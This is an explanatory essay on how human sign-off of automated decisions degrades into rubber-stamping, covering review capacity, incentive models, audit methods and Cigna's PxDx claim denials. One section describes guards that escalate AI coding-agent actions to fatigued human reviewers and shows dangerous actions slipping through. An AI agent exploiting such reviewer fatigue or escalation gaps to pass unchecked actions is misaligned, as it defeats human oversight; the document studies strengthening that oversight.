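# When human approval of automated decisions becomes a rubber stamp: review speed, incentives and evidence

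## What human sign-off is for, and how to tell when it has failed

Benefit offices, hospitals, banks and employers increasingly let software propose decisions about people, which take effect only when a named employee signs off on them. Legislators and managers treat sign-off as a safeguard because software makes mistakes, and somebody should look for them before anyone loses a job or a pension. In a number of documented cases, employees approved proposals without checking them, or checked them too briefly to make a difference. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without a check that could have changed the outcome.

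In hiring, the same manager may give both kinds of approval. After a scoring tool ranks the applicants, the manager reads the answers of someone near the top and occasionally decides that the score is too generous, but rejects everyone at the bottom in one batch without opening a file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found something similar when it looked at how employers recruit. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, employers generally argued that people were really involved, because managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the regulator frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and that they rubber-stamped the low scores or did not intervene at all.

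The two approvals differ in whether the reviewer could have said no, which takes more than a reject button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions, borrowed from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its proposal, real freedom to disagree, and the intention to do the job properly. The reviewer also needs time. Company records show that medical directors at the US insurer Cigna, the doctors it employs to approve or deny claims on medical grounds, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, too little time to read a medical file.

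Throughput and review capacity are easy to confuse. Throughput is the number of cases a reviewer decides in a given time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on keeping AI-generated submissions within what reviewers can handle, defines review capacity as the reviewer time available in a period for checking at the required depth. A manager can raise throughput by telling reviewers to decide faster, but that does not increase review capacity.

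Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. It is probably the cause of rubber-stamping that psychologists have studied most, but there are others. A caseworker with four hundred files and a deadline may distrust the software and approve its output anyway, and training against automation bias would not help with that.

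### Which jobs survive without the check

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes policymakers who insist on a human in an automated process for rarely stating what the human is there to do. It lists nine possible roles, three of which matter most for sign-off. The first is correction, which covers two separate jobs, catching errors and weighing individual circumstances. The second is carrying responsibility. The third is showing that something has been done, which for sign-off often means showing that the institution has met a legal duty.

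Michigan's unemployment agency provides an example of human review as a way to catch errors. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, accused some people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that involved a human reviewer. Human review may well explain the gap, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Either way, a 44% error rate suggests that the review was a weak check.

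Weighing circumstances is a different job, because a proposal that is right on average can be wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. That estimate doesn't apply to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct for this.

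Both of these jobs stop being done as soon as the reviewer stops reading. The other two continue, because someone still signed and can be held responsible, and the file still shows a human step. Crootof and colleagues call this last function a "stand-in" role, in which the human serves as proof that something has been done, and they suspect that many humans in the loop currently play it. That proof may not satisfy a court. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority AEPD, reproduces official guidance that an organisation cannot escape the EU's data protection provisions on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. Some of the other roles on Crootof and colleagues' list survive in a reduced form. Signing still slows the machine slightly and keeps a person employed. A reviewer can still give the applicant reasons, but they will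 be made up afterwards.

When human sign-off becomes a rubber stamp, it no longer protects the person the decision concerns, but the institution can keep nearly everything it was getting from the signature. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly criticizes government oversight policies for assuming, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If that assumption is false, the requirement reassures the public about software that nobody is checking.

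The best-known name for the leftover job of carrying responsibility comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that the operators had to judge, and managers had ignored a recurring filter problem. Elish does not think every automated system works this way. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, in part because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.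 The concept fits sign-off a little awkwardly, because Elish's operators acted in an emergency on bad information, whereas a reviewer who approves four hundred unread files usually knows it and deserves some of the blame. It fits the institution's side rather well, though, because requiring a signature determines in advance which person will be closest to a failure and so likely to be blamed for it.

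*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised an older doubt, based on industrial control rooms, about whether people can do the error-catching job at all. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Skills also decay without use, so the longer the system works well, the less able the operator is to step in. And vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Not all of this applies to sign-off. A claims reviewer has to act on every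 case instead of watching for rare events, and most claims don't need an immediate decision. Many proposals also depend on facts that the software does not have, so the person may know better. But Bainbridge's closing remark does apply to sign-off. People can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, but they are less effective under it.

### Why a 99% approval rate proves nothing by itself

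The figure institutions most often have is the agreement rate, the share of machine proposals that their reviewers accept. Its complement is the override rate, the share that reviewers change or reject. Institutions need the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, which neither figure measures.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals rejected | Approved | Override rate | Detection rate |
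|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 990 | 1% | 100% |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects ten at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 990 | 1% | 1% |
| Catches 44% of errors, objects to 10% of right proposals | 4.4 | 99 | about 897 | about 10% | 44% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the absent reviewer differ by only one percentage point, and the reviewer who rejects at random has the same approval rate as the perfect one. The reviewer in the last row overrides the most decisions, but their detection rate is far below the best.

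In symbols, let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of right proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the log contains only the left-hand side. An outsider who knows *p* from somewhere else can get a bit further, because *d* can never be larger than the override rate divided by *p*. With 10 errors in 1,000 and a 1% override rate, that ceiling is 100%, which is no help. With 200 errors in 1,000, the same 99% approval rate would mean that the reviewer had caught at most 10 of 200, or 5%. So a high approval rate can be damning, but only next to independent evidence that the machine is often wrong.

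The rates in the last row come from *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts checked the system's ratings, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts disagreed with 44% of the false ratings and 10% of the correct ones. Yet they rarely revised their own ratings, so a log of revisions would have recorded few of these disagreements. This is another reason to distinguish detection from override.

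Worse, as Naito points out, institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones that reviewers catch. Among *V* proposals in a period, reviewers catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). If reviewers stop looking, *d* falls, the number of known errors falls with it, and the reports to management look just as they would if the software had improved.

### Evidence that can tell the reviewers apart

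The direct way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to plant errors, putting proposals known to be wrong into the queue to see whether the reviewer stops them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these planted errors canaries and suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting errors regularly and recording both accuracy and speed, wherever the test harms neither the reviewers' work nor the people whose files they review. The ICO's audit guidance *Human review* lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

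The detection rate measured with planted errors depends largely on which errors are planted. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of false ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Using only a few planted errors also makes the estimate imprecise. If a reviewer stops five out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%. Planting many more would narrow that range, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her objection seems weaker when only a few errors are planted for measurement, particularly if reviewers learn afterwards which cases were tests.

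Most systems already record time stamps, so collecting them adds almost no expense. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and for times that fail to rise when cases get more complex. No single threshold works for every task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. For a given task, an auditor can work out the shortest time in which anyone could read the relevant material, and count the approvals that took less. Even these may follow a proper review, because a reviewer could spend an hour reading in another program and then approve a whole batch at once. Long times are even harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have left the window open while away.

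Records of which files the reviewer opened are more direct evidence, and they can confirm or rule out that innocent explanation if they cover every program in which the reviewer might have done the reading. They are also the natural way to check the hiring managers at the bottom of the list. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, reasoning that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But reviewers can open a file without reading it, just as Bainbridge observed that plant operators who had to keep a log to stay attentive could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Reviewers who learn that their employer counts opened files will open them whether or not they read them. Mitchell and colleagues concede this, and also that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer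 can use for other purposes.

Independent re-review means that a second person decides a sample of the same cases. The EDPS gives a sampling rate of 10% as an example and says the sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, which would have exposed the unread low scorers. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and ideally not the machine's proposal either, because automation bias may otherwise affect both reviewers. When errors are rare, finding them takes many reviews. A 10% sample of the 1,000 proposals above contains, on average, one wrong proposal. Where the decision calls for judgement, two careful people will sometimes disagree, so an auditor needs to know how often that happens before treating disagreement as evidence of a mistake.

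The remaining check is appeals by the people affected, but people don't appeal errors in their favour, and they may not appeal errors against them. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and proceeded if they didn't reply. Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If an office denies 1,000 claims, ten claimants appeal and eight win, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8 to 998, even if the appeal body is always right. None of these methods, except perhaps a complaint from outside, covers cases that never reached a reviewer. Many systems decide some cases alone and hand over only the rest, a step called escalation, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will identify the cases it is unfit to decide.

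Time stamps and access logs can show that a check did not happen, but not that one did. Planted errors can be used to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but only the kinds that somebody thought to plant. Blind re-review can find other kinds if the sample is large enough. Successful appeals show that particular people suffered wrong decisions, without showing how many others did.

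## Theory: how workload and incentives push checking towards zero

A reviewer with full authority to reject decisions may still stop checking them, either because there is too little time for the number of cases or because checking brings the reviewer more trouble than benefit. Both causes produce the same fast approvals in the log, but they need different remedies. Hiring more staff relieves a shortage of time but does nothing about reviewers who wouldn't use the extra time to check.

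### Too many cases for the minutes available

Naito puts the time problem as an inequality. Suppose *V* cases arrive in a period, each needs *L* minutes at the depth the institution requires, and the reviewers have *C* minutes between them. Real review is then possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

A single reviewer with a 480-minute day can handle 48 cases that need ten minutes each. If 480 cases arrive, the reviewer has a tenth of the time required and must either pass nine cases in ten unread or give every case one minute. Naito calls the inequality a hypothesis that still needs calibrating against real institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but *L* is easy to manipulate, because an overloaded office can always make the inequality hold again by quietly deciding that a case needs less reading.

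How much damage the shortage does depends on how quickly errors come to light as someone reads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a wrong proposal catches the error with probability

*d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/5)

so that the first minutes are the most productive and later ones add less and less. If 5% of proposals are wrong, a 480-minute day goes like this:

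| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 86% | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| 96 | 5 | 63% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 240 | 2 | 33% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 480 | 1 | 18% | 4.4 | 19.7 |

A reviewer with ten times the cases misses about sixty times as many errors, because there are ten times as many errors and each one is six times as likely to get through. The busier reviewer also catches more errors, more than four a day instead of about two. A manager who judges reviewers by the mistakes they find would conclude that the busier reviewer was doing better.

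The curve makes skimming look more effective than it is for many files, because it gives the reviewer some chance of spotting an error from the first second. If it takes two minutes to open a medical record and find the relevant page, one-minute reviews miss all 24 errors. An office in that position would do better to read 48 cases properly and admit that it left the other 432 unread.

### When checking doesn't pay the reviewer

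Now suppose that time is plentiful, and ask how much of it a self-interested reviewer would use. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, although economists have published close relatives of it. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the share of proposals that are wrong
- *q*, the chance that a missed error later comes to light
- *F*, what the reviewer then suffers in blame, rework or lost pay
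- *k*, the effort of overruling the machine
- *w*, the value to the reviewer of a minute spent on something else
- *τ*, the number of minutes that sets how slowly errors show themselves (5 in the table above)

The reviewer picks the reading time *t* that maximises

*p*·*d*(*t*)·(*qF* − *k*) − *w*·*t*, where *d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)

With probability *p*·*d*(*t*) there is an error and the reviewer finds it. That spares the reviewer an expected penalty of *qF*, but overruling the machine costs *k*. The minutes cost *w*·*t* whether or not anything turns up. One more minute of reading brings in *p*(*qF* − *k*)/*τ* · exp(−*t*/*τ*), which shrinks as the reading goes on, and the reviewer stops when it has shrunk to *w*. Solving for *t* gives

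*t*\* = *τ* · ln[*p*(*qF* − *k*) / (*wτ*)]

If *p*(*qF* − *k*) is no larger than *wτ*, even the first moment of reading isn't worthwhile, so the best choice is to spend no time reading.

This example uses *τ* = 5, *w* = 1, *k* = 0, an error rate of 10% and *F* = 1,000, which makes being found out as bad for the reviewer as losing about two working days. If 50% of missed errors come to light, the reviewer spends 11.5 minutes on each case and catches 90% of the errors. If 20% do, the reviewer spends 6.9 minutes, and if 5% do, no time at all. A rate of 5% is plausible, because Cigna estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal, and an appeal doesn't always get back to the doctor who signed.

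This reviewer already knows that one proposal in ten is wrong. They have no automation bias, so training them to distrust the software would change nothing.

Checking can also stop abruptly. Suppose again that a reviewer must spend two minutes on the file before any error can show. The benefit of checking now has to make up for those two minutes as well, and the reviewer's best choice drops from about six minutes to none when the chance of exposure falls below roughly 11%. So a small fall in the number of appeals could in principle end review in an office where it had seemed to work well.

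If the effort of overruling, *k*, exceeds *qF*, perhaps because disagreeing means a long form and an awkward call to a supervisor, the reviewer has no reason to look for errors, because they wouldn't act on one. More generally, a reviewer who hasn't checked will tend to give whichever answer takes less effort, so hurried review can be lenient or harsh. Rejecting a patent application takes more work to write up than granting it, and examiners with less time per application grant more patents. An insurer's doctor who receives a ready-made denial, however, can simply sign it.

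### Why a better machine gets less scrutiny

The error rate *p* sits inside the logarithm, so a more accurate machine lowers the best reading time. With half of missed errors coming to light, the reviewer above spends 11.5 minutes per case when 10% of proposals are wrong, 3.5 minutes when 2% are, and none at 1%. The share of all proposals that are wrong and slip through is

*p*·(1 − *d*(*t*\*)) = *wτ* / (*qF* − *k*)

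and *p* has dropped out. It comes to 1% at all three error rates. The machine has become ten times more accurate, and the people on the receiving end are exactly as likely to suffer a wrong decision as before. The whole improvement went into saving the reviewer's time. Only once the error rate falls below 1% do they start to benefit. The exact cancellation is a quirk of the exponential curve, but some offsetting would happen with most plausible curves.

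Checking a better machine less isn't necessarily a mistake. If errors become rare and minor enough, nobody should be checking. But the reviewer weighs *qF*, their own expected penalty, while someone else bears the harm. Suppose a missed error harms a claimant as much as losing 10,000 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, fifteen minutes of checking would be worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the reviewer spends none.

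Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying workers to keep checking gets more and more expensive as the AI improves. In their model, a worker receives answers from an AI system that is wrong with probability *p*, and chooses how hard to look for mistakes. If the worker is indifferent to risk and pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected pay needed to keep effort above any fixed level grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Other pay schedules can slow this growth, but the required pay still goes to infinity as *p* approaches zero. Ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem, because most of them land on cases the AI got right, and a worker passes those without checking anything.

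Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer decides how common they are. If workers earn a bonus for each planted error they correct, their effort depends on the planting rate instead of the machine's accuracy. In the illustration above, if one proposal in fifty is a planted error and catching it earns the reviewer 1,000, the reviewer spends 6.9 minutes on every case even if the machine makes no mistakes of its own. This assumes that workers know the planting rate and can't tell a planted error from an ordinary proposal. Yin and colleagues tested their statistical method on survey and protein data with an assumed effort curve, so the result is theoretical and provides little evidence of how tired caseworkers would react.

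Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, whose earlier result Yin and colleagues generalise, call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying the better system, by dropping the human and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. The summary also recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the model, the reviewer checks nothing when the overall error rate is 1%. But if all the errors fall in a tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 10%. A reviewer who can recognise those cases reads each one for 11.5 minutes, ignores the rest, and lets through a tenth as many errors as before, even though the machine is no more accurate overall.

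Cachon argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. In the model, that means a smaller *τ*. At a 10% error rate, halving *τ* cuts the reviewer's time from 11.5 minutes to 7.5 and raises detection from 90% to 95%. Review times can therefore fall while detection improves, which makes it hard to diagnose rubber-stamping from time stamps alone.

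The central prediction has at least some support. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with a better AI system spent less time on each résumé than recruiters with a worse one.

A reviewer's reading time per case is the smaller of what the workload allows, *C*/*V*, and what the reviewer would choose, *t*\*. The reviewer who wants to spend 11.5 minutes on each case can do so for up to 41 cases a day. With 480 cases, that reviewer has only one minute for each, and extra colleagues would help a great deal. The reviewer who faces a 5% chance of exposure spends no time on any case, whether there are 480 of them or five. An institution can find out which kind of reviewer it has by cutting the caseload and seeing whether reviewers read for longer.

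### What the employer rewards

Employers influence most of the quantities in the model, and many employers reward speed because they can measure it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work. Their example is a builder remodelling someone's home. The owner can check whether the work finished on time, but can't put attention to detail into a contract.

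The builder divides one stock of attention between speed and detail, and doesn't mind working up to some limit without extra pay. With a fixed fee, the builder doesn't care how that effort is split and will do as the owner asks. With even a small bonus for finishing early, the builder does better to spend every hour on speed, so attention to detail falls to zero. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus, even when the builder is perfectly willing to bear risk.

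If the builder were a claims reviewer, closing cases would be the measurable part of the job and checking them the part that is hard to measure. A bonus for closing cases would then be worse than no incentive scheme, and a league table or daily quota may well have the same effect as a bonus. The result is more extreme than real life because it assumes workers don't care how they divide their effort, whereas a conscientious doctor would give up some speed pay to read a file. It still seems right that rewarding speed reduces checking, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. They also find that employers should group tasks by how easily performance can be measured. For sign-off, that might mean having one person clear routine cases quickly and another check the doubtful ones without a target.

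Even an employer who can recognise careless work may choose not to pay for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study a worker who always succeeds when careful and sometimes succeeds when careless, and whose pay can't go below zero. In an invented example, success is worth 100 to the employer, a careless worker succeeds nine times out of ten, and being careful takes extra effort that the worker values at 4. Care adds 10 to the expected value of the work, which is more than the effort it takes. But a careless worker still collects the wage for success nine times out of ten, so that wage has to reach 40 to make care worthwhile for the worker. An employer who could get careless work for less than 30 will settle for it.

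Fahn and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse by reducing the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for careful work. If the effort gap in the example grows from 4 to 6, the wage needed for care rises from 40 to 60. They base that assumption on studies of writing, customer support and similar tasks. The assumption seems to fit sign-off well, since a reviewer can appear to do acceptable work by clicking a button under a finished proposal.

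The argument so far assumes that the employer wants the checking done. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes the inspection game, game theory's standard model of enforcement, as a contest between an inspectorate with limited resources and an operator who may gain from breaking the rules. Its applications range from nuclear safeguards to ticket checks on trains, and in all of them the inspectorate wants to deter violations. In an office, the employer is the inspectorate and also sets the pace of work.

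Suppose a reviewer can check a case or skip it, and the employer decides whether to audit without knowing which the reviewer did. Skipping saves the reviewer 10, but the reviewer loses 1,000 if an audit finds the skipped check. An audit costs the employer 60, and finding a skipped check is worth 600 to the employer. Neither side can settle on one fixed choice, because nobody would skip if the employer always audited, making the audits a waste of money, and everybody would skip if it never did. In equilibrium, the reviewer is indifferent between checking and skipping, and the employer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The employer therefore audits 1% of cases, so that the reviewer's expected loss from skipping equals the 10 saved. The reviewer skips 10% of cases, so that the employer's expected gain from an audit equals its cost of 60.

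How often reviewers skip checks therefore depends on what the employer gains by catching them. If catching a skipped check were worth only 50, an audit would never recover its cost, so the employer wouldn't audit and reviewers wouldn't check. An institution that saves money on wrong denials, or mainly wants to clear its backlog, may even lose by finding a skipped check, because it would then have to reopen the case. Such an institution can get rubber-stamping without asking for it, by setting a fast pace and never auditing.

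The incentive to check also depends on who pays whom after an audit. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2010), in *Inducing Good Behavior*, note that in standard theory fines discourage shirking whereas bonuses encourage it. An employer who owes a bonus whenever an inspection finds good work has a reason to inspect less often, and workers can foresee this. In their experiments, also summarised in the briefing *Inducing Good Behaviour*, bonuses did not make people work harder, and the joint earnings of employers and workers were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. Workers earned less with fines than without them.

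This is consistent with the bonus for planted errors because, in Yin and colleagues' model, the employer fixes the planting rate in advance and sticks to it. Commitment changes the inspection game too. If the employer binds itself to auditing slightly more than 1% of cases, whatever the results, a reviewer can always expect to lose by skipping a check. An employer who profits from haste has no reason to make that commitment, so a regulator or a court would have to impose it.

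### Load that keeps growing

The inequality *V* × *L* ≤ *C* describes a single period. Naito also asks how long an institution can keep satisfying it when load grows at a compound rate, as an investment does, while capacity grows by the same fixed amount each year. Compound growth always wins in the end. If capacity starts at *s* times the load, load grows at a yearly rate *g*, and each year adds a fraction *a* of the original capacity, the time *T* until load overtakes capacity satisfies

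(1 + *g*)^*T* = *s*(1 + *aT*)

If the workload grows 30% a year and the office hires no one else, doubling capacity delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and each year hires another tenth of its original staff, runs out of spare capacity after about 3.9 years. A permanent 95% cut in workload delays overload by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, because it changes the rate at which spare capacity disappears. With fixed capacity, cutting growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining.

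Naito argues that more accurate software would speed up review mainly by reducing the time spent judging whether a proposal is right. Reviewers would still have to work out what kind of claim each passage makes, and drafting a reasoned rejection would take as long as before. Better software may also bring in more cases. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

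The argument applies to institutions where anyone can submit, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Patent filings in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito explicitly excludes settings like diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload. A health insurer or benefit office probably falls in between, since the number of people it covers puts some limit on the number of claims. The theorem's date of overload also holds only if compound growth continues until then, which it may not.

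### When asking more makes review worse

Reviewers can also tire, so each case sent for review can weaken the review of the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for people who approve the actions of AI coding agents, which are programs that run commands and edit files on their own. Software called a guard scores each proposed action for risk, automatically allows those with low scores, and sends the rest to a person.

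Turan labelled 125 such actions by hand, most of them deliberately difficult, and tested them on a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with every further review, down to 20%. The guard therefore has to escalate enough actions for the reviewer to catch its mistakes, but not so many that the reviewer becomes unreliable.

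| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases the safest rate is well below 100%. But Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed their fatigue curve, and says the pattern results from that assumption. The percentages also reflect a weak guard and a small set of hard actions, so nobody should take 64% as a target.

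Turan builds on earlier work in learning to defer, a field that trains systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to pass to a person. Most of that work assumes the person is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as a curve that rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shape. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Each case passed to the person moves them one step along the curve, and they recover only between sessions. On four sets of images, a system trained to take the curve into account was more accurate than systems that ignored it, when both left the same share of cases to the machine. The tests used the curve to simulate the person, which clearly favours a system that expects fatigue. *Learning to Defer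 under Expert Drift* (2026) continues this line of work.

The basic conclusion holds even if the reviewer never tires. Suppose the reviewer with 480 minutes a day and the original detection curve faces 48 risky cases with a 5% error rate and 432 routine ones with a 0.1% error rate. If only the risky cases go to the reviewer, each gets ten minutes and about 0.76 errors a day get through, more than half of them in the routine cases that nobody read. If all 480 go to a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds apart, each gets one minute and about 2.3 errors get through, about three times as many. An office can avoid most of this increase by sorting its queue by risk and starting with the riskiest cases, but that is harder when cases arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next comes in.

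## Health insurance records: claims denied in seconds under a doctor's signature

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for a test or treatment if they judge that the patient didn't need it, but in many states a company doctor has to review the claim first. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this description of its system, and no court has yet decided who is right.

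### How PxDx produces a signed denial

PxDx is short for procedure-to-diagnosis, and at its core is a list. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, built it with his team. He says his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly say whether it uses one. The list pairs tests and procedures with the illnesses for which Cigna considers them acceptable. According to Cigna's statements and ProPublica's interviews with former employees, a claim passes through these steps:

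1. The patient has the test, and the provider sends Cigna a claim that names the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the pair. If the list allows it, Cigna can pay without anyone looking at the claim.
3. If the list doesn't allow it, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a whole batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about 10 seconds.
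5. Cigna sends the patient a letter with the doctor's signature, refusing payment because the test was not medically necessary. The patient can appeal.

An internal spreadsheet lists how many PxDx cases each medical director handled. One doctor handled 121,000 in January and February 2022, another more than 80,000, and a third more than 63,000. If all the figures cover the same two months, these three doctors signed most of the 300,000 denials. At 1.2 seconds per case, the busiest spent about 40 hours on PxDx, or one working week in two months, though these cases probably made up nearly all of that doctor's decisions.

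The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The table compares this with slower reviews and counts two months of full-time work as 320 hours.

| Time per claim | Basis for the figure | Doctors' time for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | A former doctor's account of 50 claims in 10 seconds | 17 hours | 0.05 |
| 1.2 seconds | Average in Cigna's records, as ProPublica reports it | 100 hours | 0.3 |
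| 4 minutes | Reported Cigna target for requests made before treatment | 20,000 hours | 63 |
| 10 minutes | Assumed time for a careful reading | 50,000 hours | 156 |

PxDx never showed the doctor the file, so it would be misleading to call this overload. Doctors given half as many claims would still not have read any of them. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". He said reviewing every denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and Cigna would have to hire many more medical directors. In terms of Naito's inequality, Cigna appears to have set the reading time a case needs to zero.

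Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't report that anyone's pay depended on it. The scorecard might well discourage a doctor from stopping to look for a file, though it could hardly make a 1.2-second review much faster.

### Why the savings depended on not reading

Former executives said denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse had to screen it and a medical director had to review it. Many claims were worth no more than that, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay them.

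The arithmetic is easy to set out. Let *B* be the amount of the claim, *m* the cost of making a denial, *a* the share of patients who appeal, and *h* the cost of handling an appeal. Even if the insurer loses every appeal, the average denial saves

*B* − *m* − *a*(*B* + *h*)

Suppose *B*, *m* and *h* are all $300 and 5% of patients appeal, the rate Cigna estimated for PxDx. With an ordinary review, the insurer loses $30 on each denial, so it does better to pay the claim. If *m* falls to almost nothing, the insurer saves about $270 on each denial, and denying claims continues to save money until half of all patients appeal. The calculation assumes that every appeal succeeds, so at the 5% rate the insurer would save money even if all of its denials were wrong.

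This illustration leaves out lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, and some of the savings may go to employers whose plans Cigna administers. But Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the same logic to ProPublica. He said it makes sense, from the insurer's point of view, to deny everything and see which claims come back on appeal. He and other former employees said Cigna knows that many patients will simply pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

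In 2014, Cigna considered adding autonomic nervous system testing to the list. The test is an hour of checks on heart rate, sweating and balance that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases, and it costs a few hundred dollars. Cigna was then paying for every such test without review. Its officials estimated that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added the test, though the officials acknowledged that this would create "a negative customer experience" and might increase what patients paid themselves.

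The expected saving was about $135 per denial. Having a nurse and a doctor review each of these claims, at even $200 per claim, would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the plan was supposed to save. By the former executives' figures, listing the test made financial sense only if nobody reviewed the files.

The denials may still have been right, since some doctors probably do order the test for patients it can't help. An insurer that pays every bill without checking it also does little for the people who pay the premiums. Muney says that PxDx has saved billions of dollars and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. But Cigna would also have saved money by denying needed care, as long as few patients appealed.

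### One claim, three doctors

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, in a letter signed by a medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months.

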